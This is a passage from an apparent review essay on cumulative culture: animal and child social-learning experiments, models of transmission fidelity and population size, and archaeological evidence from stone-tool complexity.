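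The failure of 66 motivated animals to invent the skill over months suggests that it lies outside the zone of latent solutions. A defender of that idea could argue that the skill was inside the zone and the demonstrations only prompted the animals to use it, but then it is hard to see what result could show that a skill lies outside. A stronger experiment would show each of two groups a different sequence that no animal invents, and check whether each group adopts the one it sees.

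In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) tested whether bumblebees could learn to open a box containing sugar solution. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which earned no reward, and then push a red tab. Three colonies had access to the boxes without a demonstrator, two for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened one. Both periods are longer than the average life of a foraging bumblebee, which is about eight days. But 5 of 15 untrained bees learned to open the box after foraging alongside a trained one.

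Training the demonstrators took about two days and worked only when the researchers temporarily put a reward under the blue tab as well. Some of the trained bees pushed the two tabs separately, while others squeezed between them in one continuous movement. All five successful learners had followed a bee that squeezed, and none of the five bees paired with a demonstrator that pushed the tabs separately learned.

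An observer bee often followed its demonstrator so closely that it squeezed through the same gap. Bridges and colleagues argue that it could reproduce the movement this way without imitating anything. If so, an animal can learn from others something it would be very unlikely to invent, without a large brain or the ability to turn what it sees into its own movements. The chimpanzee result therefore doesn't settle whether apes copy know-how. The bee result also means that learning what one could not invent is not enough to produce a rich culture. Bumblebees have no obvious way to accumulate culture, because their colonies in temperate regions last only a year and naive queens found the next ones.

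### Where the dispute over ape culture stands

In *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, Kalan and Tennie (2026) write from opposite sides of the debate. Kalan studies wild apes, and Tennie works mainly with captive ones. They agree that all great apes have culture, in the sense of traditions that depend on social learning, and that most researchers on both sides now accept this. Researchers still dispute whether apes spontaneously copy know-how.

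Tennie's side can cite follow-up experiments that answer some of the complaints about human testers and deprived upbringings. Apes failed to copy specific actions from trained ape demonstrators, not just from people, even when the demonstrators were their mothers. Sanctuary chimpanzees also failed, as did zoo apes without the harsh laboratory past of some of the chimpanzees in these studies. Children still copied when researchers tested them behind bars.

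People have taught captive apes to imitate on command, and brain scans before and after the training showed structural changes that matched the improvement. So apes can apparently acquire some ability to copy actions if they are raised or trained in the right way. They are therefore unlikely to lack the capacity entirely, though this doesn't show that wild apes use it.

Many field researchers complain that the standard of evidence for animal culture keeps rising. They found differences between groups that genes and environment could not explain, and critics then asked which kind of social learning was responsible. They also see a double standard, because nobody demands proof that a human custom spread by imitation before calling it culture. I find the second complaint persuasive as a point about the word "culture".

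 But the mechanism still matters for the comparison with humans, because it affects how much a population can build up.

### Giving up a method for a better one

Cumulative culture also requires learners to switch from a working method to a better one when they see it. Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2013) tested this in *Basis for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees*. They gave nine chimpanzees at Kyoto University a flexible tube and a bottle of juice behind a small hole. Four used the tube as a straw and could drink 50 millilitres in half a minute. The other five dipped the tube in and licked the end, and got at most 20 millilitres in ten minutes.

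None of the five dippers discovered sucking while working alone in five daily sessions. After the researchers paired each of them with a chimpanzee that sucked, four switched, including Ayumu, the young male from the memory experiments. The fifth had paid little attention to her companion and switched only after a person showed her the technique. Both techniques used the same tube in the same hole, so the dippers must have learned more than where to insert the tube. But sucking was clearly within the zone of latent solutions, since four of the nine chimpanzees had started doing it unprompted.

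Chimpanzees were much more stubborn in *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, by Davis, Vale and colleagues (2016). Eleven chimpanzees first learned to get a token out of a clear box by pushing it through four compartments, which was slow, and they could then trade it for a grape. They later watched a trained chimpanzee take the token out through a door near the start, but only two switched to this faster method.

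The researchers next made the slow method so awkward that it typically worked about a quarter of the time. Three more chimpanzees switched, and another four switched after a person demonstrated the door, bringing the total to nine of the eleven. Of eight chimpanzees in groups without a trained demonstrator, only one found the better method. When the researchers restored the box to its original setup, seven of the nine combined the door with parts of their old routine.

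Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees copy when they are dissatisfied with their own method, without comparing it with the alternative. Davis's results fit that rule well. Such a rule would seriously hinder cumulative culture, because a tool that works well enough would hardly ever get better.

Animals that improve their technique because the old one has stopped working may not do so under stable conditions, which also limits what the later switches can show. *Chimpanzees' behavioral flexibility, social tolerance, and use of tool-composites* makes this point about an earlier study of orangutans, in which researchers blocked the easier solutions. Davis and colleagues do not call their result cumulative culture, partly because one untrained chimpanzee found the efficient method alone.

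### Children and chimpanzees at the same puzzle box

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) compared children with chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*. Their puzzle box had three stages, each building on the last. Sliding a door gave a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The chimpanzees and capuchins got carrot, then apple, then grapes, while the children got increasingly attractive stickers.

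After 30 hours with the box, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage and four others had reached the second. Trained demonstrators in four other groups did not help much. No capuchin reached the third stage in 53 hours. Of 35 children aged three and four who worked in small groups, 15 reached the third stage within two and a half hours.

The children treated the box as a shared activity. They told each other what to do, in phrases such as "push that button there", and gave away 215 of the stickers they had won. The researchers saw no such teaching or giving among the chimpanzees and capuchins. Children who got further had usually had more help or had copied more:

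| Highest stage reached | Children | Received teaching | Mostly matched others' actions | Received a sticker from another child | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| First | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 15 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

Dean and colleagues also checked several reasons why good solutions might fail to spread among animals. They found no evidence that theft discouraged the solvers, that dominant animals kept others away or that low-ranking inventors went unnoticed. The chimpanzees also kept working the controls rather than settling for carrot, and some poked stalks through the holes towards the best food available. So the conservatism that Davis saw is probably not the whole explanation here.

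From this pattern, Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity caused the children's success. But a keen, sociable child might both attract more help and persist longer with the box. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) point out in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* that a child who got no help may have lacked interest. They gave the same box to 35 children of similar age, one at a time, for 20 minutes each, and found that the children could reach the final stage without help from other children.

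So the third stage is within the zone of latent solutions for children of three and four, and their advantage over chimpanzees may come partly from being better at solving physical problems alone. The raw-cognition account predicts such an advantage, which also fits Wobber's finding that children pull ahead of apes on physical tasks at about three. But a child of that age in a British nursery has probably had plenty of practice with buttons and dials that other people designed.

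Reindl and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two definitions of cumulative culture. Some researchers count any process in which repeated invention and social learning gradually improve a behaviour. Others also require that no individual could invent the result from scratch.

Some animals probably meet the first definition. In one experiment, homing pigeons flew in pairs, and their routes became more efficient as researchers kept replacing one bird with a newcomer. Japanese macaques began washing sweet potatoes in a stream in 1953, later moved to seawater and eventually dug their own pools. But a single pigeon could in principle find the best route, and a single macaque might invent the best washing method. No animal other than humans has yet clearly met the stricter definition.

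### Whether improvement requires understanding

Experiments with adults can show how a technique improves as it passes from person to person. In a transmission chain, each participant sees what earlier ones did and then makes their own attempt. Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen had participants make paper planes, and planes made later in the chains flew further. In a 2009 study, they found that this happened whether people watched others build, received instruction or saw only the finished planes. For a simple object, people can improve on earlier work without copying anyone's movements.

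In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Maxime Derex, Robert Boyd and colleagues asked whether people also need to understand what they are improving. Each participant tried to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as quickly as possible by adjusting the position of a weight on each of its four spokes. Weights near the hub help because the wheel then needs less energy to spin. An uneven arrangement can also help by giving the wheel a better start.

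Each person had five attempts and could see the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. The wheels became faster along chains of five people. But when the researchers showed participants pairs of wheels and asked which would go faster, people later in a chain did no better than those at the start.

In a second version, participants could also write down a theory for the next person. This didn't improve overall understanding either. The theories tended to cover only one of the two principles, and people who inherited a theory concentrated on the principle it covered and neglected the other.

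These results support Boyd's view that people can refine a tool like the Inuit bow without understanding it. But a wheel with four sliding weights is well suited to trial and error, because it has few things to change and each attempt is quick and gives an exact speed. Someone designing a boat can change far more and may wait months to find out whether a change helped.

The French psychologist François Osiurak argues that improvement depends on technical reasoning, the ability to work out how objects and materials will act on one another. He thinks people need it both to make sensible changes and to understand what others show them. Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the wheel experiment in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), and this time understanding improved along with the wheels.

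That weakens the claim that understanding lags behind, but it doesn't establish whether people build better wheels because they understand more or learn more from inheriting better wheels. Participants may also have an intuitive sense of what will work that a test of explicit predictions doesn't measure.

Technical reasoning is an individual ability, so if Osiurak is right, the raw-cognition account explains part of cumulative culture. It would also help explain the toddlers' lead on causal judgements in the 2007 battery. But these experiments cannot separate reasoning from culture, because every participant had grown up with wheels.

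### Open-endedness

In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue that researchers may have been looking for the wrong difference between humans and other animals, since neither cumulative change nor faithful transmission is unique to humans. For example, a young leafcutter ant queen carries a piece of her mother's fungus when she founds a new colony. Ants have passed on their crops this way for millions of years without developing anything like human technology.

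Morgan and Feldman think human culture is distinctive because there is no obvious limit to what it can include. A pigeon's route can improve only until it is as direct as possible. Humans can also reach the limit of one technique, but then they find another. For example, refining a spear-thrower, which is a lever, will not turn it into a bow, which stores energy in bent wood. People invented both and later combined the bow with other devices.

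To explain this, they propose that humans are unusually good at keeping in mind and carrying out long sequences of goals within goals. Someone making a stone-tipped spear has to shape the stone, prepare the shaft and make glue, and making glue involves building a fire, which has steps of its own. Chimpanzees manage shorter sequences. Most of those that watched the Zambian puzzle box in use failed to solve it, even though it took only a few actions.

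The proposal does not rule out either account of human success. Culture supplies the techniques, but keeping track of nested goals seems very similar to the general memory and planning capacity that Cantlon and Piantadosi emphasise. The proposal is also difficult to test, since nobody can observe that a tradition has no limit. Researchers who use the stricter definition of cumulative culture already regard it as open-ended, so part of their disagreement with Morgan and Feldman is about how to define the term.

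### Whether culture began from nothing

These experiments make it unlikely that culture appeared in humans from nothing. All the great apes learn socially, so the last ancestor they shared with humans probably did too. Chimpanzees can sometimes learn a skill they failed to invent in months of trying, and they can combine an old method with a new one. The primatologist Victoria Horner took a similar view of Dean's results in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*. She thought that cumulative culture must be extremely rare in other species, if it exists at all, but that the data did not show that chimpanzees lack it entirely.

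Drawing on field observations, the primatologist Christophe Boesch argued that chimpanzees built some of their local techniques for cracking nuts, collecting honey and fishing for termites on top of simpler ones. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* takes this as a sign that human culture grew from foundations in our common ancestor, while noting that the chimpanzee cases are minimal by human standards. But nobody watched those techniques develop, so researchers infer their history from how groups differ today.

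The human lineage probably changed in a combination of traits that other apes have in weaker or rarer forms, such as accurate copying, tolerance of close observers and readiness to adopt a better method. Teaching in words may be the exception, since it depends on language.

A gradual origin could still have a sudden effect. If a group loses skills about as fast as it invents them, its stock of knowledge stays small however long the group exists. A slight improvement in how accurately people pass on skills could then let those skills start accumulating, without any new mental faculty.

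## Models of how knowledge accumulates

Researchers use mathematical models to study whether slightly better copying would have let knowledge build up, because they cannot rerun human evolution to check. The models leave out a great deal, but they show how a gradual change in individuals can lead to an abrupt change in what a population can do.

### How long a skill survives

If each person teaches a skill to one learner, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chain lasts 1/(1 − p) steps on average, counting the one that fails. This is 10 steps when p is 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. An increase of only five percentage points, from 90% to 95%, doubles the average life of the skill because it halves the failure rate.

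Complicated skills are harder to keep because the learner has more to get right. If a technique has ten parts and learners get each part right 99% of the time, they get the whole technique right about 90% of the time, and it lasts for about ten steps from one learner to the next. At 98% per part, it lasts for only five or six.

A skill can last much longer if each expert teaches several people. If each expert teaches two pupils and 40% of pupils learn the skill, each expert produces an average of 0.8 new experts, and the skill dies out. At 60%, the average is 1.2, and the skill tends to spread. With two pupils per expert, the threshold is 50%, so a modest improvement in teaching that crosses it can keep the group from losing the skill.

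### Losing, combining and modifying traits

A skill that lasts longer also has more chances to improve. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) tested this idea by simulating groups that gain and lose cultural traits, such as tools or techniques. Each group started with two of the ten simple traits that could be invented from scratch. At every step it invented another simple trait, combined two traits, modified one or lost one. The simulation had no individual learners. Lewis and Laland used the chance of losing a trait as a stand-in for copying fidelity, because worse copying makes traits disappear sooner.

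They varied the four probabilities, which always added up to 100%, and ran each group for 5,000 steps. They then scored each group on the number, complexity and usefulness of its traits. Knowledge accumulated only if the chance of loss was 50% or less. It accumulated a little at 50% and far more at 40%. Below 40%, it was almost certain to accumulate, as long as groups could combine or modify their existing traits.

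This threshold's position follows mostly from arithmetic. Three of the four events add a trait and the fourth removes one, so the stock shrinks if losses make up more than half of all events. Over 1,000 steps, a loss rate of 55% produces about 550 losses and at most 450 gains. Because the four probabilities had to add up to 1, a lower loss rate also meant more creativity. Lewis and Laland therefore ran a second set of simulations in which the four rates varied independently, and loss still mattered most.

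Lewis and Laland also compared the effects of different kinds of creativity. In the main simulations, the loss rate taken alone explained 75% of the variation in the score, the rate of combining traits 30%, and the rate of modifying them 10%. The rate of inventing new simple traits had no significant effect. Lewis and Laland conclude that progress depends more on combination than on modification or invention. But when the rates varied independently, modification had a larger effect than combination, and the interaction between them had a larger effect than either alone. Invention's lack of a significant effect is also partly due to the design, since no group could invent a complex trait from scratch.

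Lewis and Laland modelled groups in which a larger stock of traits changes faster. At the same loss rate of 40%, the number of traits grew exponentially in groups that mostly combined and modified existing traits, but levelled off in groups that relied more on inventing new ones. However, groups that modified traits often and rarely lost any accumulated poor versions and never settled on a best way of doing things.

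Lewis and Laland had no measurements of how accurately any species copies, so their model cannot show which side of the threshold chimpanzees or early humans fall on. Laboratory work supports the general idea. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, techniques are more likely to improve from person to person when people can teach or talk, although the paper planes in Caldwell and Millen's study improved without teaching or talking.

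### Henrich's model of skill and population size

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled the learners themselves to explain why the people of Tasmania seemed to have lost useful tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia.

In his model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. A typical learner falls short of that expert by an amount α, the copying loss. Results vary from learner to learner, and β measures how widely they spread. A few learners make a lucky mistake or try something that works, and end up better than the expert. Henrich describes these results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high values. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is then

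change in average skill = −α + β(γ + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N and γ is a constant of about 0.577.

In the formula, the most skilled of N people, the expert, is β × ln N above the average. This lead grows with N because the best member of a larger group is usually further above average. If everyone could copy the expert perfectly, the average would rise by that amount. In practice, learners fall short of the expert by α − γβ on average, which is a little less than α because a few very good results pull the average up. Average skill rises if the expert's lead is larger than this shortfall and falls if it is smaller.

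The two balance when the number of learners, N, equals exp(α/β − γ). This break-even size is about 83 learners when α/β is 5, 616 when it is 7, and 4,550 when it is 9. The table shows the change in average skill per generation for an easier and a harder skill, with β set at 1.

| Learners | Easier skill (α = 5) | Harder skill (α = 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.51 | −2.51 |
| 100 | +0.18 | −1.82 |
| 400 | +1.57 | −0.43 |
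| 1,000 | +2.48 | +0.48 |
| 4,000 | +3.87 | +1.87 |

If a population falls from 1,000 learners to 400, it keeps improving at the easier skill, though more slowly, and starts to lose the harder one. If better copying then lowers α for the harder skill from 7 to 6.5, the 400 learners start to improve at the harder skill again, by about 0.07 per generation. Without better copying, the population would have to grow by about 65% to get the same benefit.

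Knowledge accumulates more easily when learners' results vary widely. Everyone in the next generation copies the best performer, so one lucky success can outweigh many failures. With α at 7, raising β, the spread of results, from 1 to 1.2 cuts the break-even population size from 616 to about 190.

The formula keeps α constant at every skill level, so skill would rise forever in a population above the break-even size. Real techniques presumably get harder to copy as they become more elaborate, in which case skill would stop improving once the copying loss matched the expert's lead. A population of 100 could then sustain skills with α/β up to about 5.2, a population of 1,000 up to about 7.5, and one of 10,000 up to about 9.8. Each tenfold increase in learners raises this limit by the same 2.3, so population growth alone would not make skill explode.

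### Whether learners can find the best performer

Henrich's result depends above all on learners being able to find and copy the best performer. If they can't, they don't benefit from the better performer that a large population contains.

Henrich also worked out a version in which some learners copy their parents instead of the best performer and, on average, lose no skill in doing so. If only a fifth copy the best performer, skill rises or falls a fifth as fast, but the break-even population size stays the same. If everyone learned only from their parents, population size would make no difference.

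In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) points out that the assumption is cautious for explaining lost skills, as Henrich was doing, because people who chose their teachers badly would lose skills even sooner. But it makes gains easier to explain. Vaesen tested this on a related model by Powell, Shennan and Thomas, who had used population growth to explain the appearance of modern human behaviour. In their model, children learn from a parent and may then learn from a more skilled adult.

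Population size had almost no effect when learners chose the second teacher at random, and none when they preferred teachers of typical skill. Even when they favoured the most skilled, population growth beyond about 250 people had little further effect. Vaesen also replaced the Gumbel distribution in Henrich's model with a normal distribution, which only slightly weakened the effect of population size.

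In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answer a later critique by Vaesen and others. They argue that it is unrealistic to assume that people always conform or always choose at random, and that even a slight preference for successful teachers is enough for skill to accumulate. In experiments where people could either conform or copy whoever was doing best, they mostly copied the best performer when some options had clearly higher payoffs, and conformed more when they needed to coordinate. Learners can also combine the two strategies. A young hunter might copy what most of the three best hunters do, which filters out any one hunter's mistakes.

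Henrich and colleagues add that the population size, N, is the number of people who share information, which can be very different from a census count. Tests of the population-size claim against real societies are disputed. Even on their view, learners need some way to tell who is skilled. They can easily see whose arrows fly straight, but they have much more trouble seeing whose medicine works if most patients recover anyway.

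### Brains that evolve along with culture

Unlike Henrich's model, which keeps people's minds the same throughout, the cultural brain hypothesis includes their evolution. According to the hypothesis, brains evolved mainly to acquire, store and manage useful knowledge, whether an animal works it out alone or gets it from others. Muthukrishna and colleagues tested this by simulating 50 groups, each starting with ten animals, for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years at human generation lengths.

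In the simulation, a bigger brain holds more knowledge but raises an animal's risk of dying, and knowledge lowers that risk. Groups that know more can also support more members. An animal that learns alone gains knowledge in proportion to its brain size, while one that learns from others gets, on average, a fixed fraction (the transmission fidelity) of what its teacher knows. Brain size and the tendency to learn from others both evolve.

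Most simulations ended with animals that learned mainly alone. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a population as having cumulative culture only if an animal with an average brain had less than a 0.1% chance of working out the group's average knowledge by itself. Few populations met this standard, and the most important condition for meeting it was high-fidelity social learning. If every animal learned socially from the start, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity was above 85%. If every animal began by learning alone, which is probably more realistic, fidelity had to be nearly 100%. The last figure may be too high, because the researchers deliberately put social learners at a disadvantage.

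The starting point matters because copying is useless if nobody knows anything. Even in the simulations that began with social learners, animals that learned alone soon took over. Copying became worthwhile only after these animals had built up some knowledge.

The ability to learn alone also had to be in a middle range. Animals that were very good at it had little reason to copy others. If they were bad at it, there was little worth copying, and the population ended up with smaller brains and less knowledge. Knowledge also had to improve survival enough to outweigh the disadvantages of a large brain. Finally, the most knowledgeable animals could not have too large a share of the offspring. When they did, the population evolved large brains for learning alone, lost the variety that social learning needed to get started, and often died out.

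*Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) reports a separate simulation in which brains and culture could drive each other's growth in a social species that occasionally invented useful but mentally demanding behaviours. This was more likely if some behaviours helped the individual and others helped the group. Such narrow conditions could explain why cumulative culture is rare. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) similarly suggests that accurate copying may need stricter conditions to evolve than social learning in general, which is common among animals. No simulation can establish that human ancestors met these conditions.

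### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich use the phrase "collective brain" for the idea that innovation comes from a connected population more than from any one member. According to *Animal and human innovation*, they argue that living in groups and learning from others made humans more inventive and raised their IQ. They reject the view that innovations come from unusually inventive people or require an understanding of cause and effect.

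Groups that share their techniques can try more combinations than isolated groups can. A group with ten techniques can try 45 different pairs, so two such groups in isolation can try 90 in total. If the groups meet and all their techniques differ, they can try 190. The number of possible pairs more than doubles without anyone becoming cleverer. Most pairs will be useless, and someone still has to recognise a good one.

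A population can also pass on knowledge more accurately without any change in its members' brains. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists several ways to do this, including teaching, breaking a task into easier steps, and finding general principles that learners can use to check what they remember. In many hunter-gatherer societies, adults teach by letting children watch, perhaps slowing down their actions. Compulsory schooling came only after the Industrial Revolution.

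### How the models join the two accounts

In these models, the accumulation of knowledge depends on both individual ability and population. How well individuals think and remember affects how much they lose when they copy and how often they invent something, while the size and connectedness of the population affect how much knowledge lasts. Henrich says that α and β depend both on the skill and on the minds of the people learning it. He assumed that all human groups have the same mental abilities, so he attributed the differences between them to population size. That assumption makes sense for comparing Tasmanians with Australians, but not for comparing humans with chimpanzees.

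A better memory would presumably lower α for almost any skill. The general increase in brainpower that Cantlon and Piantadosi propose could therefore have pushed human ancestors over the threshold, but so could a specialised talent for learning from others. The models work the same way in either case, so we cannot use them to decide which account is right.

Accurate copying also sometimes involves working things out alone. In *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world*, Truskanov and Prat argue that exact imitation can fail when circumstances vary, and that copying combined with trial and error may pass on a skill more reliably. For example, someone learning from a potter may fail with wetter clay if they copy every movement, but can still make the pot if they experiment a little.

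Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, raises a related problem using the Price equation, the general formula from which Henrich derived his model. The equation splits a change in the average of a trait in a population into the effect of whom people copy and the effect of how their copies differ from the originals. If people prefer to learn from the singers with the most complex songs but forget enough of the hardest passages, songs become simpler with every generation. Nettle concludes that when culture benefits people, it is often unclear whether the benefit comes from cultural transmission or from the evolved minds that reshape what they learn.

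The models also support the point that cities and spacecraft are not evidence of a vast difference between individual minds. In the models, a small difference near a threshold is enough to lead to such achievements, though the actual difference may have been large.

### A change in growth rate is different from a jump

Lewis and Laland describe a "massive leap" in culture once the loss rate falls below a critical value. They are comparing groups whose different loss rates stayed fixed throughout the simulation. No single group makes such a leap in their main simulations, because each starts with two traits and gains or loses traits one at a time.

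The same is true of Henrich's formula. The harder skill in the table has a break-even size of 616. With 600 learners, average skill falls by about 0.026 per generation, and with 630 it rises by about 0.023. After one generation, the two populations differ by only 0.05, too little for anyone to notice, but after 1,000 generations they would differ by nearly 50 if nothing else changed. Crossing the threshold immediately changes whether average skill rises or falls, but the level of skill changes only as fast as people learn and discover things. Henrich likewise expects a sudden fall in population to be followed by a fairly gradual loss of skills.

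So a population that has just crossed such a threshold would not show a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, since its abilities would still be close to their earlier trend. How abrupt the change looks depends on the timescale as well as on the threshold. If a stock of knowledge grows by 1% per generation, it doubles in about 70 generations, or 1,750 years at 25 years each. The people living through this would hardly notice it, but on a chart of the last six million years the growth would look almost vertical.

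Researchers can also mistake faster progress for greater capacity. Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution*, discuss experiments that give a lone person and a chain of people the same time on a task. If the chain does better, learning from others may only have sped up progress that the lone person would have made eventually, which would not count as cumulative culture in the strict sense.

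A real jump in level is more likely if the knowledge already exists and people suddenly gain access to it. Suppose a small, isolated group meets a much larger one that has spent thousands of years improving its boats, nets and medicines. The smaller group does not have to repeat those discoveries, so its abilities can rise as fast as its members can learn from the larger group, even though their brains and copying accuracy have not changed.

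## What the historical and archaeological record shows

The timing of human achievements is another way to compare the two accounts. If better individual brains were the main cause of human success, big gains in what people could do should have come during or soon after changes in the brain. If accumulated knowledge was the main cause, big gains could also have come long after the brain stopped growing.

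### Biology and technology in order

*The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews the evidence for most of the prehistoric steps in the table below. The date of the split comes from *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025).

| Years ago (approximate) | Step | Biological change around that time |
|---|---|---|
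| 5–7 million | Human and chimpanzee lines split | Two lineages begin to diverge |
| 3.3 million | First known stone tools | Upright walking, brains still close to ape size |
| 1.8 million | Handaxes | *Homo erectus*, with a larger brain, smaller teeth and a shorter gut |
| 780,000 | Clear evidence of fire (possible traces from 1.5 million) | Teeth and jaws shrinking over a long period |
| 600,000 | Stone tools that take many more steps to make | Brains growing and changing shape |
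| 300,000 | *Homo sapiens* | Brain about as large as today's |
| 12,000 | Farming | No known growth in the brain, but some later local changes such as adults digesting milk |
| 5,000 | Writing | None known |
| 250 | Industry | None known |

For the steps up to *Homo sapiens*, biology and technology are hard to separate because each may have driven the other. One of Key's examples is a 1.42-million-year-old hand bone with a small spur that steadies the joint between the wrist and the middle of the palm. Toolmakers may have needed that spur before they could use handaxes regularly, or long use of handaxes may have favoured individuals who had it. There are too few hand fossils from the period to settle which came first.

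Farming, writing and industry are easier to interpret. The best-known genetic change linked to farming, the ability of adults to digest milk, spread because people had started keeping herds. People in the Americas invented farming and writing independently of people in Eurasia, after the two populations had lived apart for thousands of years, so a new gene for intelligence in one population could not have caused the inventions in the other.

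Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the great leap in science and technology happened between early humans and people today, long after the split from chimpanzees. Early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn mathematics as people do now, but nobody around them could teach it.

People with brains like ours lived for nearly 300,000 years without farming, which counts against the idea that brain growth was enough by itself. Supporters of the raw-cognition account can reply that the brain first had to reach a certain capacity and that knowledge then took a long time to build up. The dates are compatible with that explanation.

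The cultural-intelligence hypothesis also needs to explain this delay, and climate may be part of the answer. *Expanding the causal menu* describes swings between warm and cold that began around 800,000 years ago and became most extreme in the last few hundred thousand years. Farming began only as the last ice age was ending.

### When tools became too complex to reinvent

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to date when toolmakers began to depend on what earlier generations had worked out. They counted the steps in making stone tools, such as turning the stone between blows or preparing the edge before striking it. They compared these counts with what individuals can manage without cumulative culture. For this baseline, they used tools made by other primates, stones flaked by inexperienced people, and experiments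 in which a knapper struck flakes from randomly chosen points.

The baseline ranged from one to six steps. Chimpanzees that crack nuts with a hammer and anvil use two. The six-step case is a termite-fishing probe made by chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo. They fray, split and trim a stem, and later renew its brush-like tip. Random flaking produced sequences of up to five steps and some pieces that resembled handaxes, so a tool can look planned even if it wasn't.

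According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), ancient toolmaking stayed within the baseline until about 1.8 million years ago. Making a tool took four to seven steps from then until about 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 after that. Paige and Perreault conclude that our ancestors probably relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago, in the Middle Pleistocene.

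This date depends partly on how far above the baseline a tool has to be. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige, 2022), an earlier version of the work, put the change at around two million years ago, partly because toolmaking at a site in Uganda about 1.8 million years old already took seven steps. That is only one more than the chimpanzees' termite probe, so a wider margin seems reasonable.

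It is also unclear how abrupt the rise was. Paige estimated that the record number of steps began to climb faster between 40,000 and 740,000 years ago. But 44 of the 56 toolmaking sequences came from the last 770,000 years, and a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually complicated one. After Paige corrected for this imbalance and for errors in dating and counting, the range widened to cover roughly the whole 3.3 million years.

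*Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* measures complexity by how deeply actions nest inside one another, rather than by the number of steps. It finds four levels in the oldest method of striking flakes and six in a later one. Toolmaking also became more complex by this measure, but the increase looks much smaller.

Colagè and d'Errico used a different method and also arrived at a date of about 600,000 years ago. They judged what kind of teaching people would have needed to pass on each of 103 Stone Age skills and customs. They concluded that some form of open explanation, perhaps with both gestures and words, existed by then, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was crucial for modern language. They acknowledge that archaeologists today may misjudge what was difficult for someone who grew up making stone tools.

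Even if the date of 600,000 years is right, it doesn't favour either account, because brains were also growing during the Middle Pleistocene. A larger brain could have made long toolmaking sequences possible, or a growing stock of techniques could have made the benefits of a larger brain outweigh its drawbacks.

### Long periods with little change

Handaxes appeared about 1.76 million years ago and were still in use 300,000 years ago, with little change. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each generation improved on the last. Older toolmaking poses a similar puzzle. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports no gap between early African sites long enough to suggest that toolmakers ever lost the skill.

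That continuity could mean that every generation learned from the one before, or that the technique was easy to reinvent. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* considers the danger, time and materials that early toolmaking involved and finds only a weak case that these toolmakers copied know-how. If they didn't, stone toolmaking in its first two million years may have been more like chimpanzee nut cracking than modern engineering.

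Paige suggests several reasons why tools might have stayed the same even if cumulative culture was developing. Hands may not yet have been strong and precise enough for some techniques, childhoods may have been too short for learning harder ones, and there were few existing techniques to combine. Archaeologists also group tools under broad labels, such as "Acheulean" for the handaxe tradition, and these labels can hide variation within a group.

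Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, but they lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years without developing anything like farming. Their toolmaking took nine to 13 steps in Paige's sample, compared with seven to 15 for *Homo sapiens* before the end of the last ice age. The sample included only six Neanderthal sequences and 11 from our own species, so this comparison could have missed a modest difference. Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* reports that some Neanderthal spear points were more complex than the blades *Homo sapiens* made at around the same time.

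Large brains did not quickly lead to rapid technological growth in either Neanderthals or modern humans. Neanderthal brains may have been less capable than modern human brains of the same size, but stone tools don't provide much evidence for that.

Tools changed much faster after handaxes disappeared, and some researchers attribute this to an improvement in the brain, such as better working memory. *The Acheulean handaxe* points out a difficulty with this explanation. Signs of modern behaviour appeared at several African sites 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, largely vanished between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and later returned. An inherited improvement would be unlikely to come and go, but a custom can disappear when the few groups that practise it die out or lose touch with one another. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* describes a related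 proposal that technology became more stable in the later Stone Age because populations were better connected.

Stone tools are evidence of only a small part of what people made and knew. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that people before 600,000 years ago might have needed cumulative culture to make wooden structures, ropes or nets that left no trace. Stibbard-Hawkes (2025), in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, examined the possessions of three present-day African forager groups and found that these objects would leave archaeologists little evidence of symbolic behaviour or complex technology. The foragers have the same mental abilities as anyone else, so a sparse archaeological site doesn't show that its occupants had simple minds.

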